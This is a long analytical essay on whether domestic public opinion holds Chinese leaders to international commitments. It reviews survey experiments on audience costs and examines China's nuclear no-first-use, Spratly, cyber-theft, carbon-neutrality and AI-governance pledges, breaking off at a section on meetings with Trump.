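| Displayed force | 5.2 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Used force without Chinese casualties | 2.3 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Used force with Chinese casualties | 15 | 12 | 13 |

The 12-point rise after a verbal threat is slightly smaller than the 16 points Tomz found. The February result for that threat could be due to chance, because only about 200 people read each version, but the October result is statistically significant.

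Fearon's model requires the penalty to grow as a crisis escalates. It grew among Tomz's American respondents, who disapproved most of a retreat after casualties, but it did not grow steadily in China. Li and Chen suggest that Chinese citizens give their government credit for displaying its strength, which offsets some of the blame for backing down. They may be right, but each group had between 620 and 690 people, so gaps of five or six points between groups are close to what chance could produce. The data support the existence of a penalty at every level of escalation more strongly than they support a dip in the middle.

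Most of the new disapproval after a verbal threat came from people who would otherwise have been neutral. The neutral share fell by 7.6 percentage points. The approving share fell by 4.3 points, which could be due to chance. In the United States, the new disapproval came mainly from people who would otherwise have approved.

Averaged over all four kinds of retreat, the penalty was also smaller when the invasion would hurt China's interests (6.6 points) than when it would not (12 points). This gap may be due to chance too, but Tomz's results had the same pattern. A simple explanation would be that when citizens already disapprove of China staying out, they have less room to disapprove more if it also breaks a threat.

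### A broken promise to send peacekeepers

The invasion scenario suits Americans better than Chinese respondents. China's official doctrine opposes intervention in other countries, and Li and Chen point out that the closest precedents a Chinese reader might think of are the wars in Korea and Vietnam, where the "invader" would be the United States. So they wrote a second scenario, about something China actually does, and presented it to another 2,114 people in May 2015.

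In this scenario, a war between two countries has caused a humanitarian crisis, and the United Nations has voted to send peacekeepers. China must decide whether to take part. Li and Chen varied who had started the war and why, how much China would have to contribute, and whether failure would hurt China's interests. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of four decisions. In every version, the mission failed and the crisis worsened.

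The changes below are in percentage points, compared with the 527 people who read that China had stayed neutral and sent nobody.

| What China did | Respondents | Change in disapproval | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised troops and sent them | 530 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Promised troops and never sent them | 526 | +7.3 | −9.2 |
| Sent troops and withdrew them midway | 531 | +10 | −11 |

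Disapproval was 7.3 points higher when the government promised troops and never sent them than when it stayed out without making a promise. This is the most useful number in the Chinese research on audience costs because the promise was the only difference between the two cases. In both, the government sent no troops and the mission failed.

Respondents were no more critical of a government that promised to send troops and did so than of one that stayed out. This seems to count against the idea that some people disliked China's offer itself, much as Kertzer and Brutger argued that some dislike a threat whether or not the leader retreats. The promise may have annoyed people and sending the troops may have won them back by the same amount, but nothing in the results suggests this.

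The 10-point rise after a withdrawal is harder to interpret. China had spent money and risked soldiers by then, and respondents may have thought its departure caused the mission to fail. They could have objected to those things without caring about the promise. The difference between 7.3 and 10 could also be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that citizens think it worse to abandon a commitment partway than never to act on it.

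Li and Chen also had respondents explain their ratings in their own words. Of the 256 usable answers from people who disapproved of a broken promise, 158 (62%) cited damage to China's international reputation and credibility. One respondent wrote that "backtracking or empty talks with no action" would make a country lose its credibility in the world. Another 19% worried about China's security and economy, and 13% thought that taking part was the right thing to do, for instance because China is a permanent member of the Security Council. A few objected to the whole undertaking, including one who said the government should first deal with corruption, unemployment, pollution and several territorial disputes.

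Among respondents who disapproved when China had made no promise, 58% said that China ought to have helped and 28% mentioned its interests, both complaints about the policy. Reputation was the main complaint only among people who had read about a broken promise. This supports the view that they were reacting to the inconsistency.

Breaking a promise clearly raised disapproval, but the government still had more supporters than critics. Of the 1,057 people who read about a broken promise, 264 (25%) disapproved. The reported averages imply that about 16% disapproved when China made no promise and stayed out. They also imply that around 42% approved of the government after a broken promise, compared with about 52% when there was no promise.

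At the end of the survey, Li and Chen asked everyone about national reputation in general, and 78% said it was very important and that countries must honour their commitments. Another 17% thought it depended on the situation, and 5% put national interests above everything else. Many people who endorse the principle evidently do not hold their own government to it when it breaks a particular promise. One of the more sceptical respondents said that the United States had broken its commitments and was still powerful.

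The promise in this experiment was also a promise to act. Breaking it saved China trouble but did not increase its power, so citizens might judge a broken promise of restraint differently.

### Who objects

In the invasion experiments, Li and Chen found a smaller penalty among Communist Party members (6.3 points) than among other respondents (11 points). They think this casts some doubt on Jessica Weeks's idea that regime insiders hold leaders to their word. That doubt seems overstated to me, because ordinary members are a poor stand-in for the officials who could remove a leader.

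Very few of the party's roughly 100 million members have any say in who leads it. Only 161 party members read the version in which China stayed out, so the difference between 6.3 and 11 could easily be due to chance.

Evidence from Russia also suggests that a government's supporters are the most forgiving. In *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes*, Smetana (2025) tested whether Russians disapprove when their leaders threaten force and then back down. They did, but the effect was significantly stronger among opponents of the leadership than among its supporters. Russia under Vladimir Putin is a personalist regime, so the result shows that citizens can dislike empty threats even where elites have little power to punish the leader for making them.

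An autocrat loses little when his opponents find another reason to oppose him, unless it makes them more willing to act. Alienating neutral citizens, as the Chinese government did in the invasion experiments, could matter more. There is little sign in either country that a broken commitment turns a leader's firm supporters against him.

### Can the answers be trusted?

Respondents who fear the authorities may hide their disapproval. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) looked for this in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in 2020. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership.

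Carter and colleagues then used a list experiment, which lets people express an opinion without revealing it individually. People in one group read three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in another group do the same with those three statements and a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for Xi. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement. The researchers estimated support for Xi at between 65% and 70% with this method. Across their questions, direct answers overstated support for the regime by an average of 28.5 points.

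Other researchers have found much less concealment. *Making the List*, by Nicholson and Huang, used list experiments to study trust in government and found that respondents overstated it by 5 to 14 points, according to Carter and colleagues. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese citizens did not give more politically correct answers after hearing that a survey had links to the party. How much people conceal probably depends on the question, and a question about an imaginary peacekeeping mission is less dangerous than one about Xi. In the invasion experiments, 40.7% of respondents openly disapproved of the government's actions.

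If some people hide their disapproval out of fear, the difference between randomly assigned groups could look too small, but the comparison would still be valid because each group should contain about the same share of frightened people. If 24% truly disapproved when the government made no promise and 36% when it broke one, but a third of the critics in each group kept quiet, the survey would record 16% and 24%, and a real penalty of 12 points would appear as 8.

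The error could also be in the other direction, with disapproval of broken promises overstated. "China should keep its word" is a patriotic complaint, and it may give people who dislike the government for other reasons a safe way to express that dislike.

The samples are a more definite weakness. Li and Chen recruited from a Chinese market research firm's online panel, whose members had chosen to take surveys. About nine in ten respondents in the invasion experiments had a college education, a far higher share than in the general population. The penalty was 10 points among college-educated respondents and 3.8 among the rest. But only 57 people without a college education read the version in which China stayed out, so the true figure for that group could be zero or well above 10. The experiments show how educated internet users react, but how most Chinese citizens would react remains uncertain.

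The scenarios also make a broken promise unusually easy to notice. Respondents read about the promise and the breach within a minute or so, and they are given no reason to doubt either and no official explanation. A real government might deny that it had made a promise, or say that the other side had broken the agreement first.

Finally, Li and Chen collected their data more than a decade ago, before China removed presidential term limits, the trade war, and the pandemic. Political surveys have continued, although China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, describes a more restrictive climate for research under Xi. More recent experiments in China mostly examine how a government can make a retreat acceptable. They do not repeat the peacekeeping test, so nobody can be sure that a broken promise would produce the same reaction in 2026.

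### From disapproval to punishment

Disapproval becomes an audience cost only if it can hurt the leader. Li and Chen asked respondents in the peacekeeping survey what they would do if dissatisfied with the government's foreign policy, and sorted the 2,063 answers into six groups.

| Answer | All respondents | Those who disapproved in the peacekeeping experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | 36% |
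| The government is doing fine | 15% | 7% |
| Discuss it with friends | 14% | 17% |
| Complain on social media | 17% | 23% |
| Complain to the government | 11% | 14% |
| Protest | 2% | 4% |

Many of those who would do nothing thought that ordinary people's opinions did not count. One respondent said they would take a shower and go to bed. Even the few who answered "protest" may have meant lodging an objection rather than marching, since the Chinese phrase that Li and Chen quote can mean either.

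Respondents had seemed more willing to act when asked an earlier question, in February 2014. Of those who disapproved in the invasion experiment, 52% said they would forward relevant posts online, 23% would write their own, and only 24% would do nothing. But the question offered only those three answers and "other", so it may have prompted people to choose an online response they would not have thought of themselves.

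Li and Chen looked separately at party members with degrees, whom they considered the closest group in their sample to the political elite. Half of them said they would take some action, compared with 45% of graduates outside the party. Most of that action was talking to friends, posting online or complaining to the government. Fewer than 2% mentioned protest. Party members with degrees may have better access to officials than other citizens, but their answers do not show that they could punish anyone.

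Li and Chen argue that Chinese leaders may have more to fear from angry online posts than elected leaders have from poor approval ratings, because posts can lead to protests and an overthrown autocrat may lose more than his job. The 2005 campaign against Japan, for example, began with an online petition. A government worried about protests might change its policy before any occur, so citizens could influence it without visibly punishing it.

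The authorities can allow people to complain while preventing them from organising. In a 2013 study that Li and Chen cite, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors tolerated even explicit criticism of leaders but removed posts that could lead to collective action. This policy lets the government learn what annoys people without letting them discover how many others would join them. Fear also deters people from protesting. In the list experiments by Carter and colleagues, nearly 40% of respondents indicated that fear of repression kept them from protesting against the government, compared with 8% when asked directly.

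Li and Chen acknowledge that their surveys cannot show how leaders perceive public disapproval or respond to it, so the most important step in the argument remains untested. A rise of 7 to 10 points in disapproval might make a cautious leadership hesitate, especially one that was already unpopular, but the experiments do not show that this rise would outweigh a large gain from breaking a promise.

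### How the government can lower the cost

A leader can limit the penalty from the start by keeping his threats vague. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't carry out.

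A government can therefore win approval at home by making vague threats that don't commit it to anything, so foreign governments have good reason to disregard them. An explicit commitment is more informative, because citizens can tell when the government breaks it. The same reasoning should apply to promises, although Weiss and Dafoe tested only threats.

A government that has already made an explicit commitment can try to hide a breach from its citizens. In *Strategic Censorship?*, Chung (2025) argues that an authoritarian government will suppress news of complaints about its conduct in international trade when they come from neutral countries, because such complaints could make citizens worry that their government is breaking the rules. It has less reason to hide complaints made by hostile countries, because citizens may react defensively and take their government's side.

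Foreign criticism may therefore do little to raise the domestic audience costs of a breach. The governments with the strongest motive to expose China are often its rivals, and Chinese citizens may be least inclined to believe them. A neutral accuser might be more persuasive, but by Chung's argument the censors would be more likely to block its accusations.

When a retreat is too public to hide, the government can explain it. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) tested five ways of doing so in a 2015 survey experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They compared each with a baseline in which the leader simply made concessions.

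| How the leader backed down | Approval compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Pledged economic sanctions in place of force | Higher |
| Invoked China's peaceful identity | Higher |
| Cited the cost of conflict to China's development | Higher |
| Accepted United Nations mediation | Higher |
| Gave way to American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks |

Weiss and Dafoe found that two other kinds of message raised approval. One justified restraint now by pointing to future success, and the other emphasised China's shared history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers. The second may reassure people that a government which holds back still shares their grievance, although it might seem more likely to inflame them.

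More recent studies support this. In *Win-Win Deescalation*, Koo and Quek (2024) ran an experiment during the US-China trade war and identified ways the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of a retreat by presenting it as a victory. In *Managing Nationalism*, Chan and Quek (2024) used national survey experiments to test persuasion devices that the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. These devices made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt about it. They were less effective on highly patriotic citizens, unless it was obvious to them that the government was trying to persuade them.

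All these experiments concern retreats from confrontation, so they do not show that the same messages would excuse a broken promise. An appeal to China's peaceful identity suits a government that has decided not to fight, but it would do little to excuse one that had abandoned a peacekeeping mission. Arguing that keeping the commitment would harm China's development might work better. The experiments do show that a leader can still influence the penalty after making a commitment.

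Citizens may also change their minds as they learn what a policy costs them. For *Harnessing the Masses*, Yue (2021) surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in August 2018 and January 2019 about possible outcomes of the trade war. Respondents liked China to stand firm because this strengthened its reputation for resolve, but economic losses reduced their support. In the first survey, losses had less than a fifth as much influence as reputation. In the second, after the trade war had escalated, they had about half as much, and the two were nearly equal among people with a more favourable view of the United States.

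In Fearon's model, escalation raises the audience costs of backing down. Yue's results suggest that escalation can also make people more willing to accept a retreat if the escalation hurts them. Public support for a promise might fall in the same way if keeping it becomes a burden.

Foreign governments can also affect how strongly the public disapproves. In *Untying Hands* (2022), Kai Quek found that people disapproved less of their government backing down from a public threat when the other side made a counterthreat, offered reassurance or appealed to norms. The result for counterthreats fits poorly with the finding that Chinese respondents disliked giving way to American military threats, so the effect of a threat probably depends on who makes it. Koo and Quek found that when the United States made the same claims of victory as Beijing, the Chinese government had more difficulty persuading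 its own public to accept de-escalation, even if the United States was the one backing down.

A leader who can reduce the penalty after breaking his word is less able to make credible commitments. Suppose that the penalty for a breach would be 6 if everyone heard about it and he had no excuse. If censorship keeps the news from half the public, and official explanations remove a third of the disapproval among the rest, the penalty falls to 2. In the earlier example, a leader who gained 4 by building a weapon would have kept his pledge if the penalty were 6, but he would break it if the penalty were 2. If foreign governments expect him to use these tools, they will not believe the pledge.

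It is not clear that foreigners expect this. The Americans surveyed by Takei and colleagues thought that a public would disapprove of an empty threat about as much in a dictatorship as in a democracy. But they had just read that the threat was public and was not carried out, so they did not have to consider whether a dictator's citizens would hear about it or how their television news would report it.

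China's control of information also has limits. Yue analysed more than 500,000 posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and found that what citizens discussed during the trade war differed considerably from what official messages emphasised. The government would find it hard to hide a breach that affected people's daily lives, but much easier to hide a secret weapons or computing programme, because most citizens would have no independent way to learn of it.

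An excuse that works at home does not necessarily work abroad. *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Kohama, Quek and Tago, 2024) reports experiments on the Japanese public that used a real dispute between China and Japan. Strategies that made a leader's retreat more acceptable to his own citizens generally did not repair his reputation in the rival country. A Chinese leader who broke a promise might therefore escape most of the punishment at home, but foreign governments might still be less willing to believe his next promise.

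## Do domestic audiences hold Chinese leaders to promises of restraint?

In the peacekeeping experiment, the Chinese government broke its word by doing less than it had promised. A government breaks a restraint pledge by doing more, such as putting missiles on an island it had promised not to arm or building a system it had promised not to build. Its citizens may dislike the broken promise but welcome the missiles, so the leader could gain more support than he loses.

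### Why the direction of a breach matters

Suppose that breaking a pledge lowers a leader's approval by 10 points because people dislike inconsistency. If the new policy is unpopular and lowers his approval by another 5 points, he loses 15 overall. If it is popular and raises his approval by 15 points, he gains 5 overall. A leader can therefore gain approval at home by breaking his word if the new policy is popular enough, even though people still dislike the inconsistency.

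Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated objections to inconsistency from objections to belligerence when leaders make threats. They compared approval of a leader who stayed out of a conflict, one who threatened force and used it, and one who threatened force and backed down. The first two leaders were both consistent, so if people prefer the one who stayed out, they are objecting to belligerence. The last two made the same threat, so if people prefer the one who fought, they are probably objecting to inconsistency, although some may simply have wanted a fight. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the size of each penalty depends on who the leader's supporters are.

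When a leader promises not to arm and then arms, doves can object to both the inconsistency and the belligerence, while hawks can object only to the inconsistency and may welcome the weapons. Jessica Chen Weiss's *How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?* (2019) drew on five surveys and found Chinese attitudes more hawkish than dovish, especially among the young.

People with strong views on a policy may also care little whether it breaks a promise. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin asked Americans to judge a president who restricted trade, and varied whether the restrictions broke an international agreement. The breach mattered much less to people who already favoured or opposed trade barriers than to those with no firm opinion. Casler and Clark found something similar for threats in *Trade Rage*. Americans disapproved of a president who threatened tariffs but generally supported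 him if he backed down, apparently because they did not want to pay higher prices.

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues 2015) directly tested reactions to a broken promise of restraint. In 2014, 2,226 Americans were given a scenario in which one country had invaded another. The president either threatened to send forces or said that the United States would stay out, and then either kept to that position or did the opposite. Some respondents also read that new information and military experts supported the change of course.

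| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would send forces | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would send forces | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Would send forces | Sent forces | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent forces | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent forces, citing new information | 51% |

Isolating the effect of breaking one's word requires comparing presidents who took the same action in the end. Breaking a threat lowered a president's rating by 22 points among those who stayed out, while breaking a promise to stay out lowered it by 12 among those who sent forces. Respondents rated the two presidents who kept their word about equally, so they had no strong preference for either policy, and the 12-point drop is almost entirely a penalty for inconsistency. If the public wanted military action, its support for that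 action could easily offset a penalty of that size.

The penalty for breaking the promise of restraint also disappeared when the president cited new information. Respondents who heard no explanation were more likely to assume that the president had new information if he had broken a promise to stay out than if he had dropped a threat. Levy and colleagues also suggest that people may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", in which case a leader who later changes his mind has not clearly broken his word.

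Even the 12-point result may not be reliable. Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated the experiment in summer 2021 and again found a penalty for empty threats, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. Another experiment, Kai Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), also found that audience costs can support an assurance, but Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, reports that neither that finding nor the original one has been replicated. Yoder adds that both experiments describe an acute crisis, whereas governments usually have to reassure a rival over many years.

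### Why powerful states find restraint hard to promise

Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder than signalling resolve, partly because hawkish publics are unlikely to punish a leader for abandoning a concession he had promised to an adversary. A second reason is that restraint usually makes even an honest government less secure, while a government that means to carry out a threat loses nothing by committing itself publicly. A rising power also has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it wants in the long run, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it will do once it is strong. American officials faced this difficulty with China in the early 2000s.

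Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested how power affects the assurances that accompany a threat. They asked 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands. China threatened to put pressure on American forces in the region if the United States refused, and said it wanted peaceful relations if the United States agreed. The researchers varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had come back to demand more.

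On a five-point scale, Chinese military superiority raised respondents' belief in the threat by about 0.4 points and lowered their confidence in the assurance by about 0.2. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam raised confidence in the assurance by about 0.35 and had no detectable effect on belief in the threat. The experiment did not involve domestic punishment. It suggests that foreigners who cannot see what would hold China to a promise will look at whether China kept its earlier promises.

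### No first use of nuclear weapons

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. The government published the promise at home and has repeated it for six decades. When the 2013 defence white paper left it out, foreign analysts asked whether the policy had changed. Chinese officers said it had not, and the next defence white paper, in 2015, restored the wording. The government repeated the promise in a white paper on arms control in November 2025.

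China has never used a nuclear weapon, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen to a leader who broke the no-first-use pledge. The closest case is the punishment of a subordinate. In July 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a major general at China's National Defence University, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked Chinese territory with conventional ones. The foreign ministry called this his personal view, and he reportedly received a demerit that barred him from promotion for a year. If so, the leadership was willing to discipline an officer who cast doubt on the pledge, but the case doesn't show that officers would discipline a leader who broke it.

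The public probably dislikes nuclear use somewhat. Naomi Egel and Lincoln Hines ran an online survey for *Chinese Views on Nuclear Weapons* (2021) and found that a majority of respondents opposed using nuclear weapons under any circumstances. A breach would therefore be both inconsistent and unpopular, at least in peacetime. But the respondents were judging nuclear use rather than a broken promise, so their answers do not show how much the promise itself matters to them. Some may have repeated the official position after hearing it for decades. Opinion could also be very different if China were losing a war over Taiwan.

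Self-interest explains most of China's compliance with its no-first-use pledge so far. For decades its arsenal was so small that using it first against the United States or the Soviet Union would have invited destruction in return. China also kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which gave foreign governments a physical reason to believe the pledge.

That evidence is getting weaker. The US Defense Department estimates that China had more than 600 warheads by 2024 and will have over 1,000 by 2030. China has built about 320 new missile silos and is developing the ability to launch on warning of an incoming attack. Beijing says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and that its policy is unchanged. Launching on warning would be compatible with the pledge if the warning were correct, but a false alarm could lead China to use nuclear weapons first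 by mistake. Critics also doubt that China would hold back if conventional strikes were destroying its nuclear forces.

The no-first-use pledge doesn't limit the number of warheads, so the build-up does not break it, and a domestic audience has no inconsistency to punish. But the build-up does make the pledge less easy to keep, because a country with a large arsenal on high alert gives up more by promising not to strike first than China did in 1964, when it had tested a single device.

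### The Spratly Islands

Xi Jinping said at a press conference with President Barack Obama in Washington on 25 September 2015 that China's construction in the Spratly Islands did not target any country, and that China did "not intend to pursue militarization". The Spratlys are reefs and islets in the South China Sea that China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim in whole or in part. By then China had turned seven of the reefs into artificial islands.

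Neither government included the remark in its published list of the summit's results. Chinese officials later discussed it mainly when foreign journalists raised it, and unlike the nuclear pledge, it never became a slogan at home.

In December 2016 CSIS published satellite images that appeared to show anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands. In May 2018 American news outlets, citing US intelligence, reported that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest. In 2022 the American commander in the region said China had fully militarised at least those three.

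Beijing denies that it broke its word. It says that a country can put defensive equipment on its own territory without militarising it, and that American naval patrols have militarised the sea. In 2016 the Chinese defence ministry compared the guns to a slingshot that a householder gets ready when someone is showing off his strength at the front door. Xi's wording left room for this defence, since he described an intention and did not define militarisation. But anti-ship missiles are very hard to reconcile with what he told Obama, and American officials have treated the remark as a broken promise ever since.

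The defence also resembles the excuse that worked in the American experiment, because Beijing could point to the patrols and present the weapons as a response to new circumstances. Yoder describes a related ambiguity about motive. China might want the islands for natural resources, a military base, control of shipping or reasons of national identity, and the United States cares much more about some of these aims than others. China therefore has reason to emphasise the least threatening aim, whatever its real one is.

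There is no sign that anyone in China punished Xi. At the party congress in October 2017, he listed the construction on islands and reefs in the South China Sea among the achievements of his first term. He did not mention the missiles, so he was not boasting about a broken promise, but he clearly expected the islands to be popular. Public pressure had been for a tougher policy. After an international tribunal ruled against much of China's claim to the sea in July 2016, small groups protested outside branches of the American restaurant chain KFC, and the authorities discouraged them. Citizens who wanted the government to stand up to the United States had no reason to object to weapons on the reefs.

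The visible costs came from abroad. In 2018 the United States withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in the Pacific because of the weapons on the islands. Such penalties might make a leader more careful, but they are not audience costs, because foreign governments have to impose them and cannot rely on anyone in China to do so.

### Commercial cyber theft

During the same visit in 2015, the two governments agreed that neither would use hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies, or knowingly support others who did. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Both governments published it, and China soon agreed to similar language with Britain and in the G20.

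China had agreed under pressure. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit it was preparing sanctions. Before the trip, Xi sent the party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

Hacking then seemed to decline. The American security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that the number of active break-ins it could attribute to suspected Chinese groups had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline had begun around the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement, so it may not reflect compliance. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the army and American pressure had both contributed. Some hackers may also have become better at avoiding detection.

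In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was now breaking the agreement. The next month the United States charged two Chinese men with stealing commercial secrets in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Beijing rejected the charges. It has always denied stealing secrets for its companies and describes China as a major victim of hacking, much of it American.

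The denial largely explains why nobody at home punished the government. Chinese leaders never told citizens that the government had been stealing trade secrets, so their promise not to steal them appeared to require no change. If the theft resumed, an ordinary citizen could learn of it only from foreign accusers, whom the government called liars. Citizens who did believe the Americans might have thought the thefts were good for Chinese industry.

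The people with direct knowledge of a breach were the hackers, their superiors and perhaps the companies that received the secrets, and all of them could expect to gain from it. Chinese exporters had more to fear, because the United States might respond with sanctions, but they were unlikely to know what the intelligence services were doing and had no safe way to object.

The threat of sanctions therefore explains the restraint of 2015 and 2016 better than any domestic cost does. It also helps explain why the restraint did not last. By late 2018 the United States had imposed tariffs on roughly half of its imports from China, so China had less to protect by holding back.

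### The carbon-neutrality pledge

In September 2020 Xi told the United Nations General Assembly that China would aim to peak its carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060. A country is carbon neutral when it removes as much carbon dioxide from the atmosphere as it emits. Unlike Xi's remark about the Spratlys, this pledge became a major theme in domestic politics, and Chinese officials and state media call the two targets the "dual carbon" goals.

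The government made officials responsible for carrying out its carbon pledges. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for an 18% cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output. The leadership set up a group under a vice-premier to coordinate policy. In October 2021 the leadership ordered ministries and provinces to write their own plans, and said it would count progress on carbon when it assessed local leaders. Environmental inspectors had already publicly criticised the National Energy Administration in January 2021 for letting provinces build too much coal power.

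Many Chinese officials can therefore suffer if the country misses its carbon targets. But these officials work under Xi, who does not answer to them. These rules make officials more likely to carry out a promise he still wants to keep, though he could change the rules if he changed his mind.

In the autumn of 2021 power shortages closed factories across much of China and left some homes in the north-east without electricity. The high price of coal was the main cause, but some provinces had also rationed power to meet their energy targets. The Politburo had already complained in July about "campaign-style" carbon reduction, meaning officials' rush to shut things down. After the shortages, it put energy security first. Mines increased production, and the authorities approved more than 100 gigawatts of new coal power in 2022 and again in 2023.

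Critics see the coal plants as evidence that China does not take the pledge seriously. According to official annual figures, emissions per unit of output fell by only about 8% in the first four years of the plan, which left the 18% target almost out of reach. Beijing replies that it must build a new energy system before it dismantles the old one, and that many of the new plants will back up wind and solar power. It can also point out that China has installed far more wind and solar power than any other country. Independent estimates suggest that China's emissions were roughly flat from early 2024 to the end of 2025. In September 2025 Xi added a target to cut net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035, which many climate analysts considered too weak.

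Xi suffered no visible penalty for the slow progress. Power cuts upset people in 2021, so the most immediate public pressure was to burn more coal. Xi also has little to fear from the final deadline of 2060, since he would turn 107 that year.

The pledge does have strong supporters in business. Chinese companies dominate world production of solar panels and batteries and make most of the world's electric cars. They want China to keep moving away from fossil fuels because they profit from it. Clean energy also reduces China's dependence on imported oil, much of which arrives by sea routes that the US Navy could block. These interests existed before Xi made the pledge in 2020, and they would give China reasons to build solar farms even without it.

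### Which pledges gained support at home?

Publicity explains part of the difference between these cases, but not all of it. The government announced the cyber understanding openly, but that gave no domestic group a reason to enforce it. It is more useful to ask who could find out about a breach and who would gain or lose from it.

| Pledge | Who in China could notice a breach | Who in China might welcome one | Who in China would lose |
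|---|---|---|---|
| No first use | Almost everyone | Hawks and commanders, if China were losing a war | Anyone exposed to nuclear retaliation |
| No militarisation of the Spratlys | Anyone who follows military news | The armed forces and nationalists | Hardly anyone |
| No commercial cyber theft | Mainly the people involved | Hackers' employers and the companies they supply | Exporters who might face sanctions |
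| Carbon neutrality | Officials, energy companies and people who read the published figures | Coal provinces and some heavy industry | Clean-energy companies and citizens harmed by climate change |

No first use and carbon neutrality have the firmest domestic support, and they are also the pledges whose breach would clearly hurt people in China. No comparable group supported the Spratly remark. Breaking the cyber understanding could hurt exporters, but only if the United States found out and retaliated.

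Most domestic support for these pledges is support for the policies themselves, so only a small part of what a leader would lose by reversing them would count as an audience cost. A solar company could lobby against a return to coal to protect its profits, and a citizen could oppose nuclear war out of fear of dying, without either caring that Xi had broken his word.

A pledge can still add to that support over time. Once Xi had set the carbon targets, companies could invest expecting the policy to continue, provinces could compete for battery factories, and ministries could hire people to run the new programmes. Each then had more to lose from a reversal. This ties a leader's hands to some extent, although through a different mechanism from Fearon's. The constraint comes from what people did because they believed the promise, so it takes years to build up. It is weak when a pledge requires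 no investment, as with a promise not to put missiles on a reef, because no industry comes to depend on the promise being kept.

Chinese leaders may also give the most publicity to promises they already expect to keep. Mao's government had little use for a nuclear first strike in 1964, and Xi's government wanted a larger clean-energy industry in 2020. If leaders choose which promises to publicize this way, publicity would accompany compliance without causing it. A foreign government could still learn from the publicity, because leaders who expect to break a promise have reason to keep it quiet at home. But it would learn only what the leadership intended at the time, not whether anything would stop the leadership from changing its mind.

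A test that separates domestic audience costs from self-interest would need a well-publicised pledge that the leadership later wanted to break. The closest case is the coal shortage of 2021. The leadership let its near-term target slip but kept the one for 2060, which gave officials and clean-energy companies little reason to think that Xi had abandoned the goal. He may have kept the 2060 target because dropping it would have embarrassed him at home, but keeping it required almost nothing of him, and he would have had the same reason to keep it if nobody in China had been able to punish him.

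## What has Beijing pledged on AI, and who in China would object to a breach?

Since 2023 Chinese leaders have said repeatedly that AI should stay under human control. They have not named any kind of AI that China will refrain from building, so most of their statements are not pledges of restraint. A statement about nuclear weapons comes closest.

### The 2023 initiative and the nuclear statement

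Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It lists principles for all governments and developers. Under these principles, developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", all countries, especially major ones, should be prudent and responsible about military AI, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. Beijing set itself no limits or deadlines in the document.

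On 16 November 2024 Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima. Both governments reported that the two men affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to develop military AI prudently. This is also a statement about what ought to happen, but only China decides how it launches its missiles, so Xi was talking about his own conduct, in terms specific enough that he could violate them.

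Xi gave up little by making the promise. He has centralized decision-making during his time in office, and had no obvious wish to delegate this decision to a machine. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader document on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

### Three meetings with Trump

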